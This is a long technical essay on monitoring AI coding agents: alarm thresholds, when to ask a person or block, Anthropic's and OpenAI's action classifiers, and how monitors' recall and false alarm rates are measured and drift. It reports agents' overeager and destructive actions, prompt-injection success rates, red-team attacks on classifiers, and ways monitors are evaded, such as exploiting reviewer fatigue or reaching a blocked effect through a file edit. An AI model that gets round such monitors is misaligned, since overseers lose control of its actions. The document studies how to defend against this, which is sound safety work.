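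The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. If they stayed equally reliable, the minimum would be zero and reviewing everything would catch the most harm, leaving aside the time it takes. Turan says this is a modelling result, not a finding about people. Nobody has fitted the formula to real reviewers, and it leaves out rest, so a reviewer who takes a break returns as tired as before. Turan's labels mark 83 of the 125 actions as needing a person's approval or a block, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

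The percentages in the table therefore don't show how much a real team should review. Turan's reviewer also starts out too capable. Even when completely exhausted, it catches 20% of harmful actions, which is more than Anthropic's testers caught early in their sessions. Alert volume is also a security concern, because an attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue.

### Do people treat agents' alarms like analyser warnings?

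The argument for favouring precision assumes that people receive alarms about agents the same way they receive warnings from static analysers. This is only partly true for human reviewers.

The resemblance is strongest in how people react to noise. Claude Code's users write rules to silence prompts, much as programmers switched off whole categories of warnings. In the chemical plant experiments, people ignored alarms when they couldn't check them or had too much else to do, even though the alarm system's error rates stayed the same. So how people respond to an alarm depends partly on the circumstances in which it arrives, as it did for Infer at Facebook.

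Inattention does more damage when an agent is waiting for permission than when an analyser raises a warning. A careless reviewer ignores the warning, but the quickest way to clear a permission prompt without losing the work is to approve it, which lets the command run.

Most permission prompts appear because a command belongs to a category that needs approval, not because a monitor flagged it as suspicious, so their precision is probably close to the base rate of harm. Experiments with higher-precision alarms suggest that people might read prompts more carefully if they saw them only for the few actions a monitor rated most dangerous. Nobody seems to have tested this with people who review agents.

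The evidence supports sending reviewers fewer alerts, but it gives little reason to expect that they will then catch most harm. Air traffic controllers coped well when nearly half of their alerts were false, but they were already following the aircraft when an alert sounded. A programmer who returns to a permission prompt after ten minutes of other work has often seen none of the steps that led to it.

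## Asking a person or blocking automatically: where to set the threshold

When a monitor flags an action as possibly harmful, it can ask a person to decide, or it can block the action automatically, give the agent a reason and let it look for another way. If people approve most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, blocking may be the better response, but it also stops harmless actions that a person would have allowed. The choice depends on how likely the action is to be harmful and on the downsides of each response.

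### Two thresholds

Suppose an action has a chance p of being harmful. Write L for the loss if a harmful action runs, B for the cost of blocking a harmless one, and R for the cost of asking a person. The person rejects a share h of harmful actions and a share f of harmless ones. The average costs are:

| Response | Average cost |
| :- | :- |
| Allow | pL |
| Block | (1 − p)B |
| Ask | R + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fB |

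If the monitor decides without asking a person, it incurs a loss only when it allows a harmful action or blocks a harmless one. Asking always incurs a loss of R, plus L if the person approves a harmful action or B if the person rejects a harmless one.

Asking is cheaper than allowing when R + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fB < pL, which rearranges to

p > (R + fB) ÷ (hL + fB)

Blocking is cheaper than asking when (1 − p)B < R + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fB, which rearranges to

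p > ((1 − f)B − R) ÷ ((1 − h)L + (1 − f)B)

A monitor with three responses therefore needs two thresholds. It allows actions below the first, asks about those in between and blocks those above the second. If the first formula gives a higher number than the second, asking is never the cheapest response. The monitor then needs only one threshold, the point at which allowing and blocking cost the same:

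p = B ÷ (L + B)

Comparing the cost of asking with the cost of the other two responses at that point shows when asking is ever worthwhile:

R < (h − f) × LB ÷ (L + B)

When L is much larger than B, the right-hand side is close to (h − f)B. If a false block wastes 10 minutes and the reviewer rejects 60% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, a question has to take less than about 5 minutes to be worth asking. Asking is never worthwhile if the reviewer rejects harmful and harmless actions equally often.

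*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a simpler rule for an agent that must either act on its own judgement or refer a decision to a person. The agent should refer the decision when its chance of being wrong exceeds the person's labour cost divided by the cost of an error. The first threshold above reduces to the same ratio, R ÷ L, when the reviewer is perfect. The paper also proves that any systematic bias in the agent's confidence raises costs. A weakness of both thresholds is that they apply to probabilities, and a risk score of 60 out of 100 rarely means a 60% chance of harm.

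### How the reviewer and the cost of a false block change the answer

Suppose each question counts as a loss of 1 unit and each harmful action as a loss of 1,000. If a unit is a minute of work, a harmful action loses about 17 hours. Suppose also, for now, that the reviewer never rejects a harmless action. The table compares a hypothetical careful reviewer, who catches 90% of harmful actions, with one who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did.

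| Cost of a false block | Reviewer's catch rate | Allow | Ask | Block |
| -: | -: | :- | :- | :- |
| 2 | 90% | Below 0.11% | 0.11% to 0.98% | Above 0.98% |
| 2 | 13.6% | Below 0.2% | Never | Above 0.2% |
| 50 | 90% | Below 0.11% | 0.11% to 33% | Above 33% |
| 50 | 13.6% | Below 0.74% | 0.74% to 5.4% | Above 5.4% |

If an action has a 0.5% chance of being harmful and a false block causes a loss of 2, the average loss is 5 for allowing the action, about 2 for blocking it, and 1.5 for asking the careful reviewer. Asking the weaker reviewer gives an average loss of 5.3, which is worse than not asking, because that reviewer approves most harmful actions and the question still takes up time.

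A weaker reviewer brings the thresholds for asking and blocking closer together. The threshold for asking rises because each question prevents less harm, and the threshold for blocking falls because more harm gets through after asking. When false blocks do little damage, the thresholds cross and asking is never the best option.

Assigning a larger loss to false blocks makes blocking harder to justify, but it doesn't change when asking is better than allowing, as long as the reviewer never rejects harmless actions. If each false block carries a loss of 50, blocking an action that has a 5% chance of being harmful has an expected loss of 47.5. Asking even the weak reviewer has a slightly lower expected loss, 44.2, although that reviewer prevents little harm.

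Assuming that reviewers never reject harmless actions makes them look better than they are. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts, and most of the rejected commands were probably harmless. If reviewers reject 3% of harmless actions (f = 3%) and a false block has a weight of 50, the weak reviewer is worth asking only between 1.8% and 5.2%. If the catch rate is 5%, as it was for testers who had already seen 50 prompts, asking is never the best response. These results are only a rough guide because they combine real users' rejections with paid testers' catch rates.

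### What a question really costs

The cost of asking includes more than the minute someone spends reading. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts a fee for the answer plus the expected wait for the person. If the person is available in a share a of periods and each period of waiting costs w, then

R = answer fee + w ÷ a

Suppose the user's effort in answering counts as a loss of 1, each minute the agent sits idle adds 0.1, and the user checks the screen about once every 30 minutes. R, the total loss from asking, is then 4 instead of 1. If a false block is a loss of 2, asking is no longer worthwhile, even if the reviewer is always right.

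Stopping to ask a person delays work most when an agent runs overnight. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. If it had stopped at 10:05 to ask a question, it would have spent most of the night waiting for an answer.

Each question can also make later answers worse. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones, and a reviewer who could handle 25 reviews before tiring. When the monitor sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action got through 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the attack never succeeded until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions. The result follows from Turan's assumptions about fatigue, but it shows an effect that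 R leaves out, so a higher threshold for asking can raise the catch rate on the questions that remain.

Turan also looked for the best threshold when letting through one of the worst actions counted 50 times as much as a false alarm, and found that it sent almost everything to a person. We can infer little about ordinary work from this result, because two-thirds of his test actions needed approval or a block. At that base rate, asking about nearly any action would be worthwhile if the reviewer never made mistakes or got tired.

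### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Claude Code's automatic mode mostly blocks instead of asking. Anthropic described the classifier behind it in March 2026.

Claude Code first applies fixed rules, which settle most actions, including file reads and edits inside the project. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier. Claude Code ignores any broad permission the user has granted, such as a rule that approves every Python command, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier.

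The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. With the tool calls alone, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A monitor's input can therefore change the balance between misses and false alarms as much as its threshold does.

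The first stage gives a one-word verdict, and actions that it passes run immediately. The second stage examines only what the first one flagged. It receives the same material but has instructions to reason carefully before deciding. An action is blocked only if both stages object. Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
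| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 0.4% is about 40 blocks out of 10,000 tool calls, which came from Anthropic's employees. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the blocked actions were harmless. If some were harmful, the true false positive rate is lower. The 17% corresponds to nine missed actions, and its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

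Anthropic later strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It gives no false positive rate for the stronger version, so the improvement may have come partly from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones.

### When the second stage pays

The second stage prevents false blocks at the price of extra misses. Suppose one judged action in 10,000 is harmful. For each harmful action there are 9,999 harmless ones, and the second stage cuts the share of them that the monitor blocks by 8.1 percentage points:

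false blocks avoided = 9,999 × (0.085 − 0.004) ≈ 810

It also raises the chance of missing the harmful action by 10.4 points:

extra misses = 0.17 − 0.066 = 0.104

Dividing 810 by 0.104 gives about 7,800. The second stage is therefore worthwhile unless an average miss costs more than about 7,800 false blocks.

| Base rate | False blocks avoided per harmful action | Cost of a miss above which the second stage doesn't pay |
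| -: | -: | -: |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 77 false blocks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 81 | 780 false blocks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 810 | 7,800 false blocks |

If each false block delays an agent by 10 seconds, 7,800 of them add up to about 22 hours. At a minute each, they add up to 130 hours. Most unwanted actions would take far less time than either to repair, but a deleted production database could take far more. The choice depends on the average repair time, so a few disasters can determine it. In the earlier invented set of 100 harmful actions, one deletion that took 2,000 hours to repair brought the average to 24.5 hours. At 10 seconds per false block, that average is just high enough to make the first stage alone the better choice.

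The break-even figure is uncertain because it depends on the 52 overeager actions. If the second stage really added only 5.2 points to the miss rate, the figure would double to about 15,600. The calculation also assumes that both test sets represent the same kind of work.

An operator can make different choices for different actions. The cautious first stage could make the final decision on commands that delete remote data, while the second stage reviews the rest. That would prevent some of the most harmful misses without bringing back false blocks on routine commands. Anthropic hasn't published results for such a split.

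### Why a false block costs an agent little

When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a denial instead of the command's result, with an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. This is why Anthropic describes the effect of a false block as "a single retry". If a block ended the session, a false block would also lose all the unfinished work.

*ToolSafe* (2026) compares two ways for a monitor to respond when it detects an attack. Ending the run made agents safer but noticeably reduced the number of harmless tasks they finished. Returning feedback and letting the agent continue improved both safety and task completion.

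Giving an agent a clear reason for blocking a command can help it finish the task without doing damage. In one test by Wu and colleagues, the user asked for a database update, but the project's update command also deleted three tables. Their monitor blocked the command and explained that running it would lose data. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update script. Across 102 dangerous tasks, agents finished 60.8% safely with this monitor and 17.6% with no monitor. The monitor typically took 3.2 seconds per decision, and undoing a blocked command added about 1.5 seconds.

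Most of these blocks are correct, however, and a false block may be harder to work around because the agent's first plan was already right. Ji and colleagues provide a rough check. They ran their 128 ambiguous prompts with Claude Code's permission checks off, then with automatic mode on. The agent completed 38 prompts safely with the checks off and 42 in automatic mode. On requests to restart services, the classifier made 13 false blocks and only 1 correct one, yet safe completions rose from 14 of 32 to 19. One correct block can't explain five more successes, so chance probably played a part, but the false blocks didn't visibly reduce safe completions.

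*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that blocked agents often fail to recover by retrying. It tested a monitor that checks each tool call against formal rules, using five small models on customer service tasks. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks with no monitor, 68.9% when the monitor reported only that a call had not run, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The monitor stopped 1,702 calls across the last two conditions, but agents recovered from only 34 denied actions without the hint and 48 with it.

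Many of those calls, such as canceling a non-refundable ticket, had no permitted alternative. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read data but not to change it, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. A false block does little harm only if the agent has another way to do the job. The small models may also have been worse than larger ones at finding alternatives, although the hint didn't help the largest of the five, which did better with a denial alone.

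### Blocking first and asking later

An agent that can't find another way may have to ask the user after all. Suppose a retry costs c, and a share s of blocks lead to an acceptable alternative. In the remaining cases the agent asks, at the same cost as if it had asked immediately. The average cost of blocking first is then

c + (1 − s) × cost of asking

Blocking first costs less than asking immediately whenever the cost of a retry, c, is less than the cost of asking multiplied by s, the share of blocks that agents recover from. If agents recover from half of all blocks, for example, blocking first is better as long as a retry costs less than half as much as asking. This comparison doesn't depend on how likely the action is to be harmful or how good the reviewer is, although allowing the action may still cost less than either option.

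The formula assumes that the agent's alternative to a blocked action is harmless and that the agent recovers equally often from correct and mistaken blocks, but either assumption could be wrong. In the AmPermBench job task, an agent blocked from using the usual command could still get the same effect by editing a file. The block would prevent no harm if the agent made that edit and the monitor didn't check it.

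Repeated blocks are a sign that retrying isn't working. The agent may be pursuing something harmful, or the monitor may keep wrongly blocking a harmless task. Claude Code therefore falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, as in an automated script, it ends the run.

This fallback also limits how noisy a blocking monitor can be. With a false positive rate of 8.5%, a harmless session with 200 judged actions would average 17 false blocks. If the errors were independent, about a quarter of such sessions would reach the limit of twenty. The first stage alone would bring back many of the interruptions that automatic mode was meant to remove. At 0.4%, the same session averages 0.8 false blocks. The figure of 7,800 assumes every false block is equally minor, so it probably understates the benefit of the second stage in long sessions.

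If the agent really is attempting something harmful, falling back to manual approval means a person may approve what the classifier has blocked three times. The person might be more careful after such an unusual interruption than after dozens of routine prompts, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test this.

Codex instead stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry. The retry goes through review again, and the reviewer can still refuse it if the policy forbids that kind of action. This makes a hurried approval less likely to let a harmful command through.

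### OpenAI's Auto-review

Auto-review, the agent that replaces a person as Codex's reviewer, also blocks actions without asking the user first. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues published in April 2026, it reviewed 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Under manual approval, Codex would have asked about all 720.

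On these figures, users receive 240 times fewer questions, close to OpenAI's estimate of roughly 200 times fewer. The agent recovered from four of the seven denials, so blocking first would be less of a burden than asking if a retry is less than 57% as burdensome as a question. Seven denials are too few to estimate the recovery rate precisely, but Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex recovers from more than half of denials in internal use.

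Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer receives the results of tool calls and can run its own read-only checks. It could check who owns a job before deciding whether the agent may cancel it. But this access also exposes the reviewer to text planted by an attacker.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against Codex with Auto-review and in none against Claude Code in automatic mode. Anthropic reports that with no reviewer, the same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's model and 0.09% against its own, so most of the gap comes from the agents, not the reviewers. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

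In its own tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to run code or send data out. The denial rate for attacks fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. OpenAI attributes this drop mainly to cases that were not serious enough to deny. If so, part of the miss rate depends on how much harm the reviewer should tolerate.

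The figure for false blocks is harder to interpret. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved in a sample of internal sessions from March 2026. If a tired user had approved something harmful and Auto-review denied it, the denial would count as a mistake. The remaining 0.9% therefore measures disagreement with users, and it equals the false positive rate only if those users were always right. The sample also can't show whether Auto-review would have denied the requests that users rejected.

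If the users were right, about 6.5 of the 720 reviewed actions (0.9%) were wrongly denied. The snapshot contains only seven denials, so nearly all of them may have been mistaken. A monitor like this would fall far short of Google's standard for code review, but its users might hardly notice, because each mistake leads to a retry or, less often, a question.

### Does blocking need higher precision than asking?

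Google sets a stricter standard for checks that break the build than for checks that comment in code review. A programmer can dismiss a false comment in a moment, but a false build error stops their work. This suggests that a monitor needs higher precision to block an action than to ask a person about it.

The opposite view is that a monitor that blocks agents can have lower precision than one that asks people, because an agent can retry hundreds of times without becoming annoyed or careless. OpenAI's code review team similarly accepts oversensitive checks in training but wants precise ones for programmers.

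Both views follow from the same formulas with different losses. Suppose a programmer loses 10 minutes to a false build error and 1 minute to a code review comment, and a fault that reaches users wastes 30 minutes. If programmers fix 95% of the faults that comments point out, blocking wastes less time on average than commenting only when the chance of a fault is above 78%. If they fix all of them, the threshold is 90%. It would be higher still if one bad check stopped many programmers at once. Google can demand near-perfect precision from its build checks because review comments are a quick and effective way to handle less certain warnings.

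An agent's monitor often lacks that alternative. If a harmful action causes a loss of 1,000, a false block causes a loss of 2, and the reviewer is the weak one, blocking is worthwhile once an action has a 0.2% chance of being harmful. At that threshold, 499 of every 500 borderline alarms can be false. If the monitor could only allow or ask, it should ask only once the chance reaches 0.74%. Blocking is therefore justified at lower precision than asking here, because asking is more burdensome and prevents less harm.

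If the burden of a question is less than about (h − f) times that of a false block, the monitor should block only when it is fairly sure. Otherwise it should block on weaker evidence and save its questions for agents that get stuck. Published figures support the second policy for routine coding with agents that can retry. They support the first when a block ends a long run or leaves the agent no other route, because the unfinished work then becomes part of B. In that case the operator should also count false alarms per session, not per action.

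The argument for favouring precision assumed that alarms about agents go to people, as warnings from static analysers do. The comparison mostly fails when the alarm goes to the agent instead. A programmer can ignore a warning or switch off the tool, but an agent can't ignore a denial, because the command hasn't run. There is also no evidence that false blocks make agents dismiss later ones.

Programmers at Google reported correct warnings as mistakes until the message explained the problem, and agents similarly need to know why a call failed. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, naming the broken rule reduced how often agents repeated a blocked call. It also raised task completion for four of the five models.

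Users still judge the monitor by its results, and they can turn it off if false blocks slow agents down or leave tasks unfinished, just as programmers abandoned analysers. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto who found that the rare blocks in his sessions made sense. The engineer is a satisfied customer quoted in Anthropic's own publicity, so his experience may not be typical.

### Different thresholds for different actions

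Harmful actions and false blocks vary in how much damage they do, so one threshold can't suit every action. Fixed rules are a simple way to handle the extremes. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes rules that allow common harmless commands outside the sandbox and block specific dangerous ones or require approval for them. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user's rules to deny an action or ask first apply in every mode of Claude Code, and no mode automatically approves commands that delete certain critical folders. The classifier then has to judge only the actions that the rules don't cover.

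Users choose to be asked when a mistake would be serious and they can judge the action well. The Nuro engineer uses automatic mode for all his coding but reviews comments on colleagues' code before the agent posts them. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, stopped automatic mode from approving messages to other people. Vorwerck reports that the Gusto engineer who found his blocks sensible still checks every call by hand when an agent works on production systems. He is already watching, so the wait is short, and he knows the systems. R should therefore be lower and h higher than for someone who returns to a prompt after lunch.

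Lowering the threshold for high-stakes actions works only if the monitor can tell harmful ones from harmless ones. Ji and colleagues compared requests about low-impact systems, such as a development queue, with requests about high-impact ones, such as a production queue:

| | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Low-impact systems | 12% | 9% |
| High-impact systems | 25% | 35% |

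Claude Code was rightly more cautious where mistakes would do more harm. But on the high-impact systems, it blocked a larger share of authorised actions than of unauthorised ones. The samples are small and include file edits that the classifier never judged, so this difference could be due to chance. Still, the extra caution seems to have added more false blocks than useful ones. On requests this ambiguous, more information about who owns what would help more than a lower threshold.

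### Alerts after the action has run

A monitor can also let a doubtful action run and alert someone afterwards. Nobody has to wait, but part of the damage may be permanent by the time the person reads the alert. Write V for the cost of reading it and u for the share of the loss that the person can still undo. The average cost is

V + p(1 − hu)L

A late alert is better than allowing the action silently when p > V ÷ (huL), and better than asking first when p < (R − V) ÷ (h(1 − u)L). Both conditions can hold only if u, the recoverable share of the loss, is larger than V ÷ R, the share of a question's cost that comes from reading it.

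Suppose a question costs 1, of which half is waiting, and the careful reviewer handles the alerts. With a loss of 1,000, the results are:

| Share of the loss that someone can undo | When a late alert beats both asking and allowing |
| -: | :- |
| 90% | 0.06% to 0.56% |
| 70% | 0.08% to 0.19% |
| 50% or less | Never |

Late alerts therefore suit actions that are probably harmless and mostly reversible, such as an unusual change to a file under version control. Their precision can be very low by the standards of code review. At a 0.1% chance of harm, 999 of every 1,000 such alerts would be false, and reading them would still be worthwhile. But this assumes that the reviewer reads the thousandth alert as carefully as the first. Facebook's nightly reports, which developers almost never acted on, suggest that the catch rate for late alerts can be close to zero. If it is, late alerts are not the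 best choice at any probability of harm.

Sending the late alert to the agent avoids that problem, but the agent must then recognise and repair its own mistake. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, which shows an agent what each command has changed after it runs. The agent reversed changes in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% when their own monitor checked the effects before making them permanent. YoloFS normally lets a person reject the changes at the end, so its results could be better with an attentive user.

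On a second set of 682 tasks, some of which involved leaks, the harm rate was 21.2% with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval at all. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a credential once an agent has sent it, which explains why late alerts didn't help. Harm may have been slightly higher with YoloFS because the two conditions used different agent software. A quick alert about a leaked credential can still be useful, since the owner can cancel the credential before anyone uses it.

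## How to measure an operating point and keep it

Choosing a threshold requires knowing the monitor's recall and false positive rate. Developers estimate both on a test set, and an operator may rely on those estimates for months while the agent, its tools and its tasks change.

### Why the area under the curve is not enough

Developers often summarise a monitor by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which measures how well it ranks harmful actions above harmless ones. AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold, so two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in use. Suppose monitor C scores 90% of harmful actions above every harmless one and the other 10% below every harmless one, while monitor D scores every harmful action above 90% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but at a threshold that flags no harmless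 actions, C catches 90% of harmful actions and D catches none.

| | Monitor C | Monitor D |
| :- | -: | -: |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 5% | 90% | 0% |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 10% | 90% | 100% |

At 5%, monitor D catches nothing because the actions with the highest scores are all harmless.

The probe that Gao tested resembles monitor D. It had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at its 5% setting and only 4 at its 10% setting. The gap between AUROC and recall comes partly from the alarm unit. Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts at a task but set the thresholds over groups of ten attempts, where one high-scoring harmless attempt is enough to cause a false alarm.

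A monitor with a higher AUROC can perform worse at the chosen operating point. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, optimising only the part of the ROC curve with few false positives. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result was exploratory, and at the 5% setting the same approach reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

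### How many harmless cases certify a limit

A developer can certify a limit on false alarms using harmless cases alone. The simplest method is to run the monitor on m harmless cases and raise alarms only above the highest score among them. The resulting false positive rate exceeds a limit α only if none of the m cases came from the top α share of harmless scores. The chance of that is (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident of staying within the limit, the developer needs

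(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − α)

For a limit of 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the developer needs at least 59 cases.

| Limit on the false positive rate | Harmless cases needed |
| -: | -: |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.4% | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The cases must be independent, because 59 similar actions from one session may provide little more evidence than one. Each case must also match the alarm unit, so if an alarm halts the agent, a case should be a whole session.

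With the minimum number of cases, the threshold has to be the highest score, which may greatly reduce recall. More cases allow a lower threshold. For a limit of 5%, Gao could use the second-highest score with 100 cases and the twelfth-highest with 372. In a test on web tasks he had only 23 cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so he set no threshold. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao did not count its zero false positive rate as a success.

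The certificate holds only if future cases resemble those used to set the threshold. In Gao's test with planted instructions, three monitors, not including the probe with the AUROC of 0.92, had thresholds certified to keep false alarms to 10%. On new tasks, each flagged 14 or 15 of 75 harmless cases (18.7% to 20%). If the new cases had resembled the old ones, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been below 0.2%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

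Certifying a false positive rate establishes nothing about recall, because the method uses no harmful cases. A monitor that gave every action the same score would pass while catching nothing. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of safety guarantees for agents, notes that guaranteeing a low miss rate requires labelled harmful actions. With n such actions, its method can guarantee a miss rate below about 1 in n + 1 only by blocking everything. For 52 actions, that limit is about 2%.

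### How uncertain recall figures are

Anthropic's miss rate of 17% on 52 real overeager actions corresponds to about 9 misses. The exact count is uncertain because Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The first stage's miss rate of 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52.

If a monitor misses a share p of n cases, a common 95% interval for its true miss rate, the Wilson interval, is

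(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. The interval is much wider for the overeager actions than for Anthropic's two larger tests:

| Test | Result | 95% interval |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Harmless actions blocked | 40 of 10,000 (0.4%) | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 57 of 1,000 (5.7%) | 4.4% to 7.3% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 9 of 52 (17%) | 9% to 30% |

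Anthropic therefore knows fairly well how often its monitor interrupts harmless work, but not how often it misses overeager actions. If 1,000 of a million actions were overeager, the monitor might miss about 90 to 300 of them. Estimating the miss rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 220 real cases. Even if the monitor had caught all 52, its true miss rate could be as high as 5.6%, by the same calculation that gives 59 harmless cases for a 5% limit.

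Small samples can still settle some questions. If a probe catches 0 of 38 cases, its recall is below about 9% at the 95% confidence level, which is enough to reject it for that kind of task.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for disagreement over labels or the bias from collecting only the overeager actions that somebody noticed, which could matter more.

### Real, synthetic and red-team cases

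Real cases are the best evidence of how a monitor handles the mistakes agents make in ordinary work, but they are slow to collect. Anthropic says its set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label the attempt.

Developers can easily produce thousands of synthetic cases and vary one thing at a time. Wu and colleagues, for example, hid the same kinds of harm in a script, a build file, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. They also included harmless twin tasks. If a monitor blocks the command that completes one of these, the block is false by construction, so nobody has to debate the label.

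The narrow interval around a synthetic result can be misleading, because the cases may not resemble real ones. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) uses real coding sessions with inserted failures, so the surroundings are realistic. But the mix of failures still depends on the researchers' choices. Only 45 of the 2,904 sessions have the highest severity, because catastrophes are hard to insert plausibly, so the set provides the least evidence about the harms for which recall matters most.

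A detector can also learn the habits of whoever generated the data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the detectors that did best within each of two benchmarks failed on the other, where their AUROC was 0.26 to 0.48 lower. The only detector that transferred judged whether each action served the user's request. The benchmarks differed in several ways, including their labels and tools, so the study can't isolate the cause of the drop.

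Red-team cases come from people trying to make the monitor fail, so they can't show how often it fails in ordinary use. They can reveal weaknesses that ordinary use would take months to expose, and they can test whether a repair works on attacks the developer has never seen.

Apollo Research's retest of Anthropic's classifier included attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Anthropic reports that, among these, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the original classifier also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the strengthened one would miss about 7.8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence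 interval, and it warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

### Why an operating point moves when nobody changes the threshold

A probe reads the internal activations of the agent's model, so a new model can change its scores even for identical text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this with probes that flag harmful prompts, a simpler task than judging an agent's actions. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later release and left the probe and threshold alone. Two updates to the open-weight model Mistral 7B had opposite effects:

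| | From the base model to the first assistant version | From the first assistant version to the second |
| :- | :- | :- |
| False positive rate | Rose from 1.01% to 15.12% | Fell by about 95% |
| Recall | Rose from 39.6% to 79.1% | Fell from 73.8% to 36.5% |
| AUROC | Fell from 0.917 to 0.911 | Fell from 0.978 to 0.973 |

AUROC barely moved after either update, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed both changes. An operator would soon notice the update that produced fifteen times as many false alarms. The other update is more dangerous because it halved the probe's recall while reducing false alarms, which the operator would see as an improvement.

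The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and at least halved in 1. Eight of those 10 increases came from nine tests in which most of the updates turned a base model into an assistant, a change operators rarely make while a monitor is in use. In the other nine tests, mostly updates between versions of an assistant, the rate at least doubled in two and at least halved in one.

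To correct the false positive rate after a model update, Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold using the new scores. This required no new labels and brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in every test where they tried it. But resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the old recall. After the update that caused the 15% false positive rate, the reset left recall at 35.1%, below the original 39.6%.

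Repairing the monitor's ranking is not enough either. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) mapped the new model's activations back towards the old model's. Judged by AUROC, this repaired all 111 combinations of monitor and update that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tried a similar repair and kept the old threshold, one version of the repair left the false positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests.

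New tasks can shift the operating point even if the models stay the same. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that relies on text similarity, with a threshold strict enough to flag none of 192 harmless replies. On new request templates and source formats, that threshold flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from another (35.9%). The strict threshold had also cut recall for the first model from 11 of 19 harmful cases to 1 of 19, so an operator would have lost most of the recall without keeping the low false positive rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) similarly warns that the curated prompts used to test detectors of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) can differ substantially from what real users write.

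New tools are a particular problem for detectors that learn from tool names. In the study of hijacked agents, using tool names could make a detector worse once many of the tools were new, and the harm grew as the share of new tools rose. Randomly hiding the tool information during training largely prevented this harm.

A monitor that tested well on short sessions can also fail on longer ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied the length of agent transcripts from 2 to 64 turns. Two of seven monitors were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this.

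### Changing the monitor's model, prompt or input

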